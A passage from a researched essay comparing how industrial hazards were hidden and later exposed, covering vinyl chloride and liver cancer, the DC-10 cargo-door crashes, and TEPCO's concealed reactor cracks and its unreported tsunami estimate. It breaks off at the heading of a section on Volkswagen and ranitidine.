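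Representatives of Dow, Ethyl, Union Carbide and the trade association met NIOSH on 17 July 1973 and described Viola's tumours at 30,000 ppm. NIOSH's staff later had no note or memory of hearing about Maltoni's tumours at 250 ppm. Rowe, who had spoken for Dow, said in May 1974, after checking his notes, that the visitors had mentioned them. An internal Union Carbide report written two days after the meeting supports NIOSH's version. It said the chances of "precipitous action by NIOSH" were "materially lessened", which would be surprising if officials had just learned of cancer at half the legal limit.

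Maltoni had presented his early results at a conference in Bologna in April 1973, so strictly speaking, the danger at workplace concentrations became public nine months before the Louisville announcement. But regulators seem not to have noticed the talk, and the American companies that understood its importance did not pass on the results. Viola's paper had not settled the matter either. Falk and Carter, two federal researchers, wrote that scientists did not widely accept that the gas caused cancer until early 1974.

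### Louisville

The section of Goodrich's Louisville plant that made PVC employed about 270 people. *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (Creech, Johnson and Block, 1974) described four men who had each worked there for at least 14 years before falling ill. The first died in January 1968 and the second in September 1971, both with a diagnosis of angiosarcoma. Doctors had diagnosed the third man with cirrhosis years before an autopsy in March 1973 revealed the cancer. The fourth was also diagnosed with cirrhosis, and his cancer was found only at his autopsy in December 1973.

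Doctors in the United States saw only about 25 cases of this cancer a year. Creech and Maurice Johnson, Goodrich's director of environmental health, reviewed the men's histories and realised that they had all worked in the same department. None reported prolonged drinking or contact with arsenic or thorium dioxide, the known causes of the disease. Maltoni later wrote that his results had prompted the investigation. Philip Landrigan, a former NIOSH official, credited careful history-taking in an editorial note added to the case report in 1997. Both accounts could be right, since a doctor who had heard about angiosarcoma in rats would be quicker to recognise a pattern in men.

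Goodrich informed NIOSH on 22 January 1974, about five weeks after the fourth man died, and issued a press release the next day. *The Wall Street Journal* carried the story on 24 January. Nicholson, Henneberger and Seidman, in *Occupational Hazards in the VC-PVC Industry*, wrote that the news "shattered the relatively complacent view" of the health effects of making plastics.

When the federal disease-control agency published the Louisville cases on 9 February, its editors still knew only of Viola's experiments and pointed out that his doses far exceeded anything workers were likely to breathe. American producers had by then known about tumours at 250 ppm for about 15 months.

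Maltoni presented his results to OSHA at a hearing on 15 February. According to OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974), the agency cut the limit from 500 ppm to 50 ppm on 5 April, and ten days later a laboratory working for the trade association reported angiosarcoma of the liver in two of 200 mice breathing vinyl chloride at the new limit. In October OSHA set the limit at an average of 1 ppm, with short peaks of up to 5 ppm allowed.

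Companies said the new limit was impossible to meet, and industry forecasts predicted costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of as many as two million jobs. An appeals court upheld the limit in January 1975. An analysis in 2000 estimated the actual cost at $278 million. One manufacturer made money by licensing its closed production system to others.

It is hard to say how many people died because Maltoni's results were kept secret. By October 1993, an industry register had recorded 173 deaths worldwide from this cancer among people exposed to vinyl chloride. In an early group of 64 cases, the typical gap between first exposure and diagnosis was 21 years, so most of the damage had probably begun before 1972. Disclosure in November 1972 might have brought the limit down about 14 months sooner, but the Louisville men had worked with the gas for 14 to 27 years before they fell ill. Keeping the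 500 ppm limit after Dow's 1961 recommendation probably did far more harm than the secrecy, and Dow's evidence was already in print.

### The companies' papers

Health/PAC Bulletin's *Disaster in Plastic* called the case a cover-up in the summer of 1976, but the proof came out later, through a lawsuit. Billy Baggett Jr., a lawyer in Lake Charles, Louisiana, represented a woman whose husband had died of cancer after working in a chemical plant. He sued thirty companies and the trade association, alleging that they had conspired to hide the danger. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History* reports that the companies sent him hundreds of thousands of documents, apparently expecting the volume to overwhelm him.

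In 1993 a larger law firm asked two historians, Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, to see whether the papers had any value. Their research led to a PBS documentary, *Trade Secrets*, in 2001 and to their book *Deceit and Denial* in 2002. The public saw the companies' records 27 years after learning of the cancer. In the recent consumer-product cases, by contrast, the regulator took no more than four years after the recall to publish its account of what a company had known.

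### Was it a conspiracy?

Markowitz was later an expert witness for a former chemical worker in Mississippi suing Airco and other companies over his liver cancer. The companies hired another historian, Philip Scranton of Rutgers University, who wrote a 41-page attack on the book. He accused Markowitz of "sustained and repeated violations" of the American Historical Association's standards. Scranton objected that the authors had suggested reviewers for their own manuscript and knew the reviewers' identities, that they quoted selectively, and that they wrote of "the industry" when there were only individual companies. The companies' lawyers also subpoenaed five of the book's eight reviewers.

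The Nation, which sided with Markowitz and Rosner, replied that university presses routinely ask authors to suggest reviewers and that eight was far more than usual. The association's vice president for research told the magazine that he saw no violation of the association's standards. The evidence of what the companies knew is in their own memos, so the dispute over reviewers has little bearing on it.

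Scranton's complaint about "the industry" is stronger, because Dow warned Goodrich in 1959 and published its findings, and someone writing to Conoco argued for telling the government. But the producers did act together on the confidentiality pledge and at the July 1973 briefing.

In History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians*, Markowitz and Rosner understood the companies' defence to be that science moves slowly, that the companies had valid reasons to doubt each result, and that they had no duty to announce a danger before they had proof. Although this is an opponent's summary, a Dow memo of March 1973 contains some of the same reasoning, proposing new tests to "refute, or to explain the European data". The argument is a reasonable case for more research, since no one had yet connected a human cancer to the gas, but it does not justify leaving the results out of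 a briefing to the institute that had asked for them.

Markowitz and Rosner told PBS that this was a conspiracy in a moral sense, but that they did not know whether it was one legally.

### Would a commoner cancer have been noticed?

In *Characteristics of cases of angiosarcoma of the liver among vinyl chloride workers*, Heath, Falk and Creech (1975) reported 13 cases at four American plants, at least 400 times the expected number. If Creech had seen four lung cancers instead of liver cancers, he would probably have attributed them to smoking.

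General death rates would have done little to reveal the hazard. After the Louisville announcement, the industry commissioned a study of its workers, which found that their overall death rate was 75 per cent of the rate for American men, with no significant excess of any cause of death. People fit enough for factory work die less often than the population as a whole, and the study included many workers who had started only recently. Joseph Wagoner, an independent investigator, looked only at workers with more than 15 years' exposure and calculated 57 per cent more cancer deaths than expected. He had reason to study this group because the angiosarcomas had already drawn attention to the danger.

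Industry minutes from 1980 mention more brain tumours than normal, with six of the 12 cases in Louisville. A 1991 study reported an excess of brain cancer, but two of its authors withdrew that conclusion two years later at the request of the industry, which had paid for the study. The epidemiologist Richard Doll pooled data from four countries in 1988 and concluded that only angiosarcoma of the liver was definitely linked to vinyl chloride.

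Sass, Castleman and Wallinga (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride*, argued that companies had suppressed evidence on other cancers. Price (2005), in *Vinyl Chloride and U.S. EPA Research*, replied for the American Chemistry Council, successor to the old trade association, that recent studies found such links weak. The Center for Public Integrity's *Making a cancer cluster disappear* reported that the industry's study may have left out deaths among exposed workers. After decades of study, researchers still disagree about whether vinyl chloride causes some brain cancers, because any effect is too small or the records are too incomplete to settle the question.

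A signature disease does not guarantee disclosure either. Creech spotted acroosteolysis, another signature disease, in the same plant in 1964, but Goodrich tried to keep it quiet. Ten years later the company told the government about the cancer within weeks. By then men had died, NIOSH was asking about the gas, and Maltoni's results were bound to be published soon.

Even a very rare cancer can go unnoticed if the cases are scattered. A review of 168 angiosarcomas of the liver in the United States between 1964 and 1974 found that 12 were in PVC workers, a share that would not have alarmed anyone reading national records. The cases at one plant stood out because a single doctor was looking after its workers. Hairdressers who breathed vinyl chloride from spray cans worked in thousands of separate salons, and The Nation reported that by 2005 no one had studied whether they had higher rates of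 cancer.

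## The DC-10 cargo door: a failure without deaths, then a crash

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engined wide-body airliner, entered service in August 1971. The danger in its cargo doors became public before anyone had died from it, unlike the danger of vinyl chloride, which became public because men had died. On 12 June 1972 a door came off a DC-10 in flight near Windsor, Ontario, and the pilots landed with everyone alive. Accident investigators publicly explained the fault within a month. On 3 March 1974 the corresponding door came off another DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people aboard died. An engineer had predicted such a crash in a memo, which stayed in company files until the lawsuits that followed.

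### How an unlocked door could look locked

The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so the air pressure inside the aircraft pushed against their latches throughout a flight. Closing a door took two steps. First, an electric actuator turned four latches around rollers on the door sill until they passed their "over-centre" position, where pressure on the door could not push back through the linkage. If the latches stopped short of that position, the load reached the actuator, and only two bolts held it in place.

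A ground crew member then pulled down a handle on the outside of the door. The handle slid a pin behind each latch, closed a small vent door and switched off a warning light in the cockpit. If the latches had not turned far enough, the pins would not fit, the handle would stick and the vent door would stay open. An aircraft with an open vent cannot build up pressure, so a badly closed door should have been harmless.

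That safeguard relied on the parts between the handle and the pins being stiff. Tests at the Douglas factory after Windsor showed that about 120 pounds of force on the handle bent them enough for the handle to fold away and the vent door to close with the pins still out of place. One of the bent parts, a tube, also pressed the switch that turned off the warning light. The handle, the vent door and the light could all wrongly indicate that the door was locked because they depended on the same flexible linkage.

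The passenger cabin lay directly above the hold. If the door came off, the pressure in the hold dropped at once while the cabin air still pressed down on the floor. Other cargo compartments on the DC-10 had vents to the cabin to relieve this load, but the rear one had none. The cables from the cockpit to the tail and the rear engine ran through the floor beams, so a collapsing floor could jam or cut them at the same time.

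### Warnings before Windsor

McDonnell Douglas had subcontracted the fuselage and its doors to Convair, a division of General Dynamics. In 1969 it asked Convair for a failure analysis, a systematic list of how parts might fail and with what consequences. According to Clyde & Co's *Case Studies in Engineering and Ethical Failures*, Convair identified nine failure sequences that could endanger lives, including the ones that later occurred over Windsor and near Paris. Nobody showed this analysis to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The analyses McDonnell Douglas submitted did not mention cargo door malfunctions.

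In 1970 a cargo door blew open during one of the company's own pressure tests on the ground, and the cabin floor failed. According to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*, FAA inspectors knew of this near miss and the agency ordered a correction, so the company had not hidden the test from its regulator.

A third warning came from three airlines, which reported that the electric actuators were failing to latch the doors. On 30 May 1972, 13 days before the Windsor accident, McDonnell Douglas responded with a service bulletin. The company blamed thin wiring and recommended a heavier gauge. It described the consequence as flight delays, since staff then had to latch the doors by hand. Airlines did not have to comply, and American Airlines had not yet changed the wiring on the aircraft that flew over Windsor.

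### Flight 96

American Airlines Flight 96 left Detroit with 56 passengers and 11 crew. The agent closing the rear cargo door could not move the handle with normal force, so he pushed it with his knee. The vent door closed slightly crooked, and he pointed this out to a mechanic, who approved the aircraft for departure. The warning light stayed off. About five minutes after take-off, at 11,750 feet, the door tore away and part of the cabin floor dropped into the hold.

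The rudder jammed, the elevators became very sluggish and the pilots lost control of the rear engine. Captain Bryce McCormick flew the aircraft back to Detroit using the thrust of the two wing engines, a technique nobody had tried before in a real emergency, according to Air & Space Magazine's *A Tale of Two DC-10s*.

NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1973) records minor injuries to eleven people. Two flight attendants fell when the floor gave way, a floor hatch struck a passenger in the face, and most of the others were hurt on the escape slides. These were the hazard's first identified victims, so Windsor was not strictly a near miss, but their injuries were far less severe than the harm the fault threatened.

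The Windsor pilots had been lucky as well as skilful. The BEA, the French accident investigator, attributes the different outcomes at Windsor and Paris to the load on the floor, since both aircraft had the same venting problem. The section that collapsed over Windsor was a lounge, empty except for the two flight attendants at the rear exits.

### What the public could read in 1972

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates air accidents, published its first findings 24 days after the flight. Its *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) described the forced handle, the false warning light, the collapsed floor and the broken cables. The board asked the FAA to require a door that could not be moved to its normal locked position unless the pins were engaged, and to require vents between the cabin and the rear hold. It argued that a loss of pressure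 in the hold "for any reason should not jeopardize the safety of the flight".

John Shaffer, who headed the FAA, replied the next day that airlines were checking the doors every 100 flying hours and would make some modifications within 300 hours, but that complete venting "may not be feasible". The NTSB's full report, adopted in February 1973, again called the missing vents a significant hazard.

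The hazard was therefore public 20 months before the Paris crash, in enough detail for an airline engineer to work out how the next accident would happen. But the NTSB's report did not mention the 1970 test or Convair's 1969 analysis, and the board held no public hearing where someone might have asked about earlier failures.

### What stayed inside

On 27 June 1972, 15 days after Windsor, Convair's director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote to his superior, J. B. Hurt, the company's DC-10 support programme manager. Applegate argued that the door's latching system had become steadily less safe since 1968 and recalled the floor's failure in the 1970 test. He thought it inevitable that cargo doors would come open during the next 20 years, and wrote, "I would expect this to usually result in the loss of the airplane". He wanted a better door and, above all, a better floor.

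Applegate's memo was partly about money, since he said Convair's long-term liability worried him. Design News' *Designed for Disaster* reports that he felt McDonnell Douglas was preparing to let Convair take the blame if anything went wrong. Convair's managers expected his changes to be expensive because airlines would have to ground the aircraft. They debated whether Convair or McDonnell Douglas would pay, and decided not to act. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981* reports that the memo never went to McDonnell Douglas. A subcontractor in that position has a reason to stay quiet, because it may have to pay to correct any fault it reports.

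The FAA had meanwhile drafted an airworthiness directive, a binding order to modify the aircraft. McDonnell Douglas proposed to issue service bulletins and run its own campaign instead, and Shaffer agreed. People usually call this a gentleman's agreement between Shaffer and Jackson McGowen, head of the company's aircraft division. In its later review of the crash, the FAA called the arrangement unprecedented for such a large and urgent safety problem.

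The most important bulletin, McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* of 3 July 1972, specified a support plate to stop anyone from forcing the handle down while the latches were only partly closed. Design News notes that the company did not mark it as an alert. Another bulletin added a small window for checking the pins, but none of the bulletins provided the vents the NTSB wanted. Shaffer said after the crash that a service bulletin was as effective as a directive, but Time's *The Great DC-10 Mystery* cites congressional records showing that several aircraft remained unmodified eight months later.

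### Paris

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 flying from Istanbul to London stopped at Orly airport. A strike at British Airways had sent many travellers to other airlines, and 216 people boarded there. The aircraft's support plate was missing, although McDonnell Douglas's records, signed by three inspectors, showed that the company had fitted it before delivery. Someone had started the associated work on the lock tube.

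The lock pins and the warning switch were also wrongly adjusted. When French investigators tested a door set up the same way, they could close the vent without excessive force. This supports the statement by the man who closed the door at Orly that he noticed nothing unusual. Nobody looked through the inspection window, which was too small to be of much use. Time reported that the man could not read, so the instructions beside the door were no help to him.

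The door came off at about 11,000 feet. The floor collapsed, six passengers fell out with their seats, and the cables controlling pitch broke. The aircraft crashed in the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later.

The French commission of inquiry concluded that all these risks had been evident since Windsor and that no effective correction had followed. It criticised the FAA's decision not to issue a directive and recommended issuing one whenever safety was at serious risk, whatever the cost. The FAA reasonably cautioned in its review that a binding order might not have saved this aircraft, because the aircraft's records wrongly showed the work as complete. That applies to an order to fit the support plate, but vents or a stronger floor might have given the pilots a chance even with the door badly closed. The NTSB had asked for vents in 1972.

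Three days after the crash, the FAA issued the directive it had held back. According to the NTSB, it required airlines to follow the bulletins that McDonnell Douglas had written between May and July 1972. As later amended, FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975) required airlines to install the inspection windows and check the door systems before an aircraft's next flight. In 1975 another directive required the DC-10 and wide-body aircraft made by Boeing, Lockheed and Airbus to have floors that could withstand a sudden loss of pressure.

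### How the memo came out

The agreement between the FAA and McDonnell Douglas became public first. Within weeks of the crash, congressional hearings established that the company had persuaded the FAA not to issue a directive. John Brizendine, the president of the company's Douglas division, admitted that the support plate was missing and said, "We do not yet have an explanation." Time's account of the hearings did not mention Applegate, but it predicted that the lawsuits might force out answers to the remaining questions.

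Leagle's *Opinion and Order* lists eleven lawsuits filed by the time of an early court order, nine of them in the Central District of California. Lawyers found Applegate's memo in the company files, and on 12 March 1975 *The New York Times* reported on the engineer's warning and said it had apparently never been sent. That was just over a year after the crash and nearly 33 months after Applegate wrote the memo. The vinyl chloride manufacturers' papers took 27 years to reach the public. Lawyers could move much faster after the Paris crash, partly because nobody had to prove what had killed the passengers.

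### Was the near miss enough?

The Windsor failure revealed the hazard because it happened in front of outsiders. Sixty-seven people were aboard, the door landed in a field, and investigators with no stake in selling the aircraft published their findings. The 1970 failure had shown the same weakness in the floor but led to no such public investigation.

The near miss over Windsor did not reveal what the companies already knew. Nobody had died, so no bereaved family was suing and no lawyer was demanding Convair's files. The incident also did not lead to an adequate repair, even though the NTSB had published its findings and recommendations. A passenger in 1973 could have learned that the door was dangerous, but would also have heard that the manufacturer was dealing with it.

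It is uncertain whether publishing the memo in 1972 would have prevented the crash. The investigators had already described how a door could come off and bring down the floor, and the FAA knew of the 1970 test. In the memo, a senior engineer at the company that built the fuselage also predicted that doors would keep coming open and that aircraft would usually be lost. The informal agreement would have been much harder to defend if airlines and passengers had read that prediction. But a better-informed regulator would still have had to insist on new floors, and Shaffer was already doubtful about vents.

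Cargo doors also failed on other aircraft. In 1987 one opened on a Pan Am Boeing 747. In February 1989 a United Airlines 747 lost a cargo door after leaving Honolulu, and nine passengers were swept out and died. The NTSB named slow action by Boeing and the FAA after the Pan Am incident as a contributing cause. The following month a DC-9 cargo plane crashed in Texas after its cargo door opened. The NTSB criticised the FAA for not requiring a better warning system even though the FAA knew that doors on that model had opened in flight before. According to the FAA's own review, it did not examine the cargo doors of other airliners until after the two 1989 accidents.

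Regulators can also act on a hazard before it causes an accident. In 2003 the FAA ordered new insulation blankets for some Boeing 767s because the existing ones could block the vents that protected the floor. It estimated that the problem affected about 739 aircraft worldwide. Its review of the Paris crash mentions no accident that prompted the order.

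## Tokyo Electric: cracks exposed before an accident, a tsunami estimate after one

Staff at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) kept two dangers at the same nuclear plant to themselves, which allows a closer comparison than the one between the vinyl chloride producers and the makers of the DC-10. Those companies differed in too many ways to show why one danger surfaced earlier than another. For more than a decade, TEPCO staff hid cracks in reactors at Fukushima Daiichi and two other plants. The company admitted this in August 2002, before the cracks had hurt anyone. In 2008 its engineers received an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground around most of the reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The public learned of the estimate in August 2011, five months after a tsunami flooded the plant and three reactors melted down.

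### How staff hid the cracks

The cracks were in steel parts inside the vessels that hold the nuclear fuel. The most important of these parts was the core shroud, a cylinder that surrounds the fuel and guides cooling water up through it. An arm of the American company General Electric (GE) inspected such parts for TEPCO.

In 1989 inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 found cracks in the steam dryer, which removes water droplets from the steam before it reaches the turbine. According to TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified*, staff reported the serious cracks to the government a month later with a false discovery date, and left the others out of the Japanese inspection report. Three cracks were welded underwater, but nobody at TEPCO recorded the repairs, and the company told GE's staff to revise their own report.

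Four years later a crack appeared in a pipe that sprays emergency cooling water onto the fuel. Staff fitted four clamps and painted them black so that nobody would notice. In 1998 government inspectors came to look at the shroud of Unit 2 after an anonymous tip. TEPCO had the cracks deleted from the English version of the inspection report so that it matched the Japanese version, and staff hid the cracks from the inspectors with a metal plate.

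Japan had no standard for how large a crack a working reactor could safely have, so a company that reported even a harmless crack might have faced a costly repair. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002) quotes a former TEPCO vice president blaming public hostility to nuclear power for the lack of a standard. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, TEPCO told the government that maintenance staff had felt bound to follow precedent even when they thought it wrong.

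The danger from the cracks is uncertain. The regulator said they had no serious effect on safety, but the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, which opposes nuclear power, pointed out that this judgment relied on TEPCO's own calculations. The group cited a warning from American regulators that a cracked shroud could come apart if a large pipe broke, disrupting the emergency cooling and the control rods.

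### The inspector's letter

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector, had worked for GE at Fukushima Daiichi. On 3 July 2000 he wrote to the Japanese government about the steam dryer, giving his name and address. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, the ministry then responsible for nuclear safety called the company the next day and asked it to check.

The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) reported that TEPCO said it could not confirm the problem, and that a government inspection in September found nothing. On 25 December officials asked TEPCO again and sent it papers that Sugaoka had signed and supplied, along with records of his conversations with officials, although government policy was to keep informants' identities secret. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* cited sources who said the early checks had failed because TEPCO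 had destroyed the inspection records and repaired the equipment.

After a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, Japan had passed a law protecting nuclear whistleblowers, but it was unclear whether the law covered a contractor's employee. The regulator discussed the question with TEPCO and decided that it did. By then GE had laid Sugaoka off for another reason, so nobody tested whether the law would have protected his job. The New York Times' *Safety Becomes Victim in Japan's Nuclear Collusion* (2011) reported that the disclosure of his identity shut him out of the industry.

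In January 2001 the new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) took over as regulator. It exchanged letters with TEPCO for more than a year without settling the matter, then went to GE, which had kept its own records. In May 2002 GE told TEPCO there might be 24 more cases, and TEPCO learned that NISA had already asked GE for the details. The number of suspected cases eventually rose to 29, and TEPCO judged that its staff had acted inappropriately in 16 of them.

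NISA and TEPCO made the affair public on 29 August 2002, almost 26 months after Sugaoka's letter. NISA said it had needed time to protect the informant and had been unsure of its power to investigate. That concern for his protection is hard to reconcile with sending his name to the company. A government committee reviewed how officials had handled the letter, but the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center complained that the review did not address anyone's responsibility.

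On 2 September TEPCO announced that its chairman, its president, the executive vice president for nuclear power and two counsellors would resign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* reported that five reactors would shut down for government inspections. Other utilities soon admitted hiding cracks too.

A month after the first announcement, a more serious deception emerged, in which staff had pumped compressed air into the containment vessel of Unit 1 in 1991 and 1992 so that it would pass a leak test. The vessel is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident. The government suspended the reactor for a year. It did not file a criminal complaint, because the three-year time limit had passed, according to *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension*, a newspaper report from October 2002. All 17 of TEPCO's reactors were out of service for a time in 2003,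 according to a *Los Angeles Times* article quoted by Tokyo Progressive.

The earliest falsification on TEPCO's list dates from 1989, so the first internal warning came about 13 years before the hazard became public. TEPCO published its internal findings, with proof of what staff had known, on 17 September 2002, less than three weeks after outsiders learned of the cracks. There was no identified victim.

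### The 15.7-metre estimate

TEPCO designed Fukushima Daiichi for a sea level of 3.1 metres, the highest recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 the company raised the figure to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and lifted some pump motors. The method relied on past earthquakes, and there was no record of a great tsunami earthquake in the deep-sea trench off Fukushima.

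That July a government research body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published a forecast that did not depend on such a record. The Headquarters concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench from northern Honshu to the coast near Tokyo. The forecast was public, but someone still had to calculate what it implied for a particular plant.

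New government rules in 2006 required power companies to recheck their plants against earthquakes and tsunamis. Around December 2007 TEPCO's civil engineers decided to apply the forecast. A TEPCO subsidiary simulated the waves from an earthquake off Fukushima, using a model of the 1896 earthquake that devastated the coast further north. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) gives the simulated water heights as 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the shore and 15.7 metres on the southern side of the site.

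Okuyama (2026), in *TEPCO and its governance*, used court testimony and prosecutors' files to reconstruct what happened to the estimate. The engineers began to study a breakwater and a seawall, but their managers were sceptical. Kazuhiko Yamashita, second in charge of the department, told prosecutors that he had felt "a strong sense of discomfort" with the figure and thought it unrealistic to build defences against it. Masao Yoshida, the department's head, told government investigators that academics could call such a wave possible, but that this was not a basis for design. Yoshida later became the plant's manager and led its emergency response in 2011.

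On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the forecast, and to keep the existing design height until the society reported. Makoto Takao, a manager among the civil engineers, testified that he "lost heart". Toshiaki Sakai, who led the group, regarded the decision as "buying time". Their colleague Toshimichi Kaneto expected the society to confirm that a large tsunami was possible and TEPCO to build defences after some delay. In 2009 the civil engineers proposed a team drawn from several departments to work on the problem, but management turned them down again.

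Accounts differ on how far up the company the estimate went. The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011) reported that senior executives Muto and Ichiro Takekuro knew of it but the board did not discuss it. *TEPCO warned of big tsunami 4 days prior to March 11*, another news report from that month, said the company had presented the estimate to its management board in June 2008.

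### What the regulator knew

In 2006, after the Indian Ocean tsunami, NISA officials held a study session with several power companies. A paper from the session noted that a 14-metre tsunami could flood the turbine buildings at Fukushima Daiichi and disable the power equipment, according to The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012). The paper did not give a reason to expect a wave that large.

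In September 2009 TEPCO told NISA about a different calculation, which used a tsunami from the year 869 and estimated a water height of nearly nine metres. NISA did not ask for new defences. TEPCO did not show the regulator the 15.7-metre estimate until a meeting on 7 March 2011, more than two and a half years after Muto's decision. Kageyama (2012), in *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late*, reported that the head of the responsible section at NISA first saw the estimates at that meeting, where TEPCO called them inconclusive. TEPCO later said that NISA had not told it to act immediately, while NISA said that one of its officials had asked the company to report soon and take appropriate measures.

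The earthquake came four days later. The tsunami reached 11.5 to 15.5 metres around the reactor buildings and cut power to the cooling systems. Two workers died in the flooded basement of Unit 4. Dozens of patients from a hospital and a care home near the plant died during or after the evacuation.

TEPCO said at first that nobody could have predicted a tsunami of that size. On 24 August 2011, after reporters had learned of the estimate from the government inquiry, NISA discussed it at a press conference. TEPCO (2011) published a chronology of its calculations the next day. In 2012 and 2013, prosecutors gathered the engineers' own accounts of the July 2008 meeting, but the public did not hear them until the engineers testified in court between 2017 and 2019.

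TEPCO's tsunami estimate became public only after the flood, when there were already victims. The warning that such earthquakes could happen off Fukushima had been public for almost nine years before the flood, but residents could not have known that TEPCO's engineers had worked out what it meant for the plant.

### Was the estimate credible?

TEPCO replied that it had run a trial calculation. Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions* reported that a spokesman called it a voluntary exercise "without reasonable wave source models". A wave source model describes how the sea floor moves in an earthquake, and a simulation needs one to calculate wave heights. Nobody had a model for the trench off Fukushima, so the engineers used one from further north.

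The government inquiry found some support for this. Its investigators interviewed seismologists, and *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of its final report, describes opinion before 2011 as divided. Some, including Kunihiko Shimazaki, thought a tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench, because the historical record was too short to rule it out. Others expected such earthquakes only where they had happened before. The government's disaster planners had left the Fukushima scenario out of their plans. TEPCO had also applied an experimental method that combined both views, and estimated a chance of about one in 10,000 per year that a tsunami would be higher than the plant's design allowed for.

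Nobody had foreseen the magnitude 9 earthquake that struck. Its tsunami seems to have combined two kinds that seismologists had studied separately. The tsunami estimate was close to the real height of the water at the plant, but partly by luck.

The parliamentary inquiry was much harder on TEPCO, concluding in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the company and its regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. In June 2012 TEPCO's old management maintained that staff could not have imagined such a tsunami, but in March 2013 the company published a reform plan accepting that it might have avoided the accident with ample preparation. Okuyama reports that the corporate affairs and planning departments had fiercely opposed this admission because former executives were likely to face lawsuits.

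Prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges, but panels of citizens overruled them, and in 2016 court-appointed lawyers charged Muto, Takekuro and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata with professional negligence over the patients' deaths. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, ruling that the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough to have obliged them to shut the plant down. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court ended the case in March 2025.

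The civil courts disagreed with one another. In July 2022, in a shareholder suit, the Tokyo District Court found the forecast credible and ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. It thought TEPCO could have made the buildings housing vital equipment watertight in time. The Tokyo High Court reversed the judgment in June 2025, holding that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami clearly enough.

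In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable to evacuees. The majority reasoned that a seawall built to match the estimate would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger. Telling the public about the estimate in 2008 might therefore have achieved little if it had led only to a wall. The effectiveness of watertight doors or generators on higher ground would have depended much less on the exact size of the wave.

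TEPCO must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault, so awards against it do not establish what it should have foreseen. Awards have continued into 2026. The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026) reported a settlement in August, and the Sendai High Court ruled in October in a case involving the town of Namie. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reported that more than 22,600 people were still displaced in May.

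The judges applied a demanding standard in these rulings because they were deciding whether to convict individuals or make them pay for the disaster. An estimate too uncertain to meet that standard can still be worth showing to a regulator. The government had told TEPCO to recheck its tsunami defences, and the company's own specialists believed that the result meant new defences were needed. NISA might have accepted the company's reasons for waiting, but for most of that time it had no chance to question them.

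### Why the cracks came out and the estimate did not

Sugaoka reported that the steam dryer had cracked and that staff had falsified the record. Both events were in the past, so an official with the right documents could check his claims without taking sides in a scientific dispute. TEPCO could alter its own files, but GE had another set. Even so, the truth nearly stayed hidden. The anonymous tip in 1998 had led to an inspection, but TEPCO's staff outwitted the inspectors, and Sugaoka's signed letter took two years to produce a result.

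The engineers who knew about the tsunami estimate had no false record to report. Their managers had openly decided, at a meeting, to seek more research. An engineer who took the number to a newspaper in 2009 would have been accusing the managers of moving too slowly, and TEPCO could have replied that an expert society was studying the question. Kaneto testified that he believed the company would eventually build the defences, which suggests another reason for staying quiet. All the engineers worked for TEPCO or its subsidiary, whereas Sugaoka worked for a contractor.

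In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO also examined why it had not prepared better for severe accidents in general. Managers had feared that admitting the need for new safety measures would help opponents suing to revoke reactor permits, or lead to long shutdowns. The company conceded that it had seen no need to tell the public about risks.

Exposing the falsified records did not make TEPCO more open about its forecasts. Katsumata became president because of the 2002 resignations and was chairman when the tsunami struck. The government responded to the scandal by requiring companies to keep records of their voluntary inspections, but this did not cover calculations such as the tsunami estimate. According to the reform plan, a reorganisation after the scandal removed the function within the power station that had overseen reactor safety.

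Japanese utility executives are still resigning over falsified data. ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026) reported in September that the president and chairperson of Chubu Electric Power were resigning over manipulated earthquake data for two reactors. Unlike TEPCO's decision to wait, Chubu's alteration of the data was misconduct that investigators could establish without knowing whether the future earthquake it concerned would ever come.

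## Volkswagen and ranitidine: hazards found by outside testers

The cracks at Tokyo Electric became known because an inspector wrote to the government. No insider alerted the government to the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars or the carcinogen in the heartburn drug ranitidine, and no doctor traced a patient's illness to either. Outsiders tested both products and reported far more of a harmful substance than the rules allowed. Volkswagen confessed 16 months after the testers' final report. Ranitidine left the American market, but scientists still haven't shown that it gave anyone cancer.

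### How a car could recognise a test

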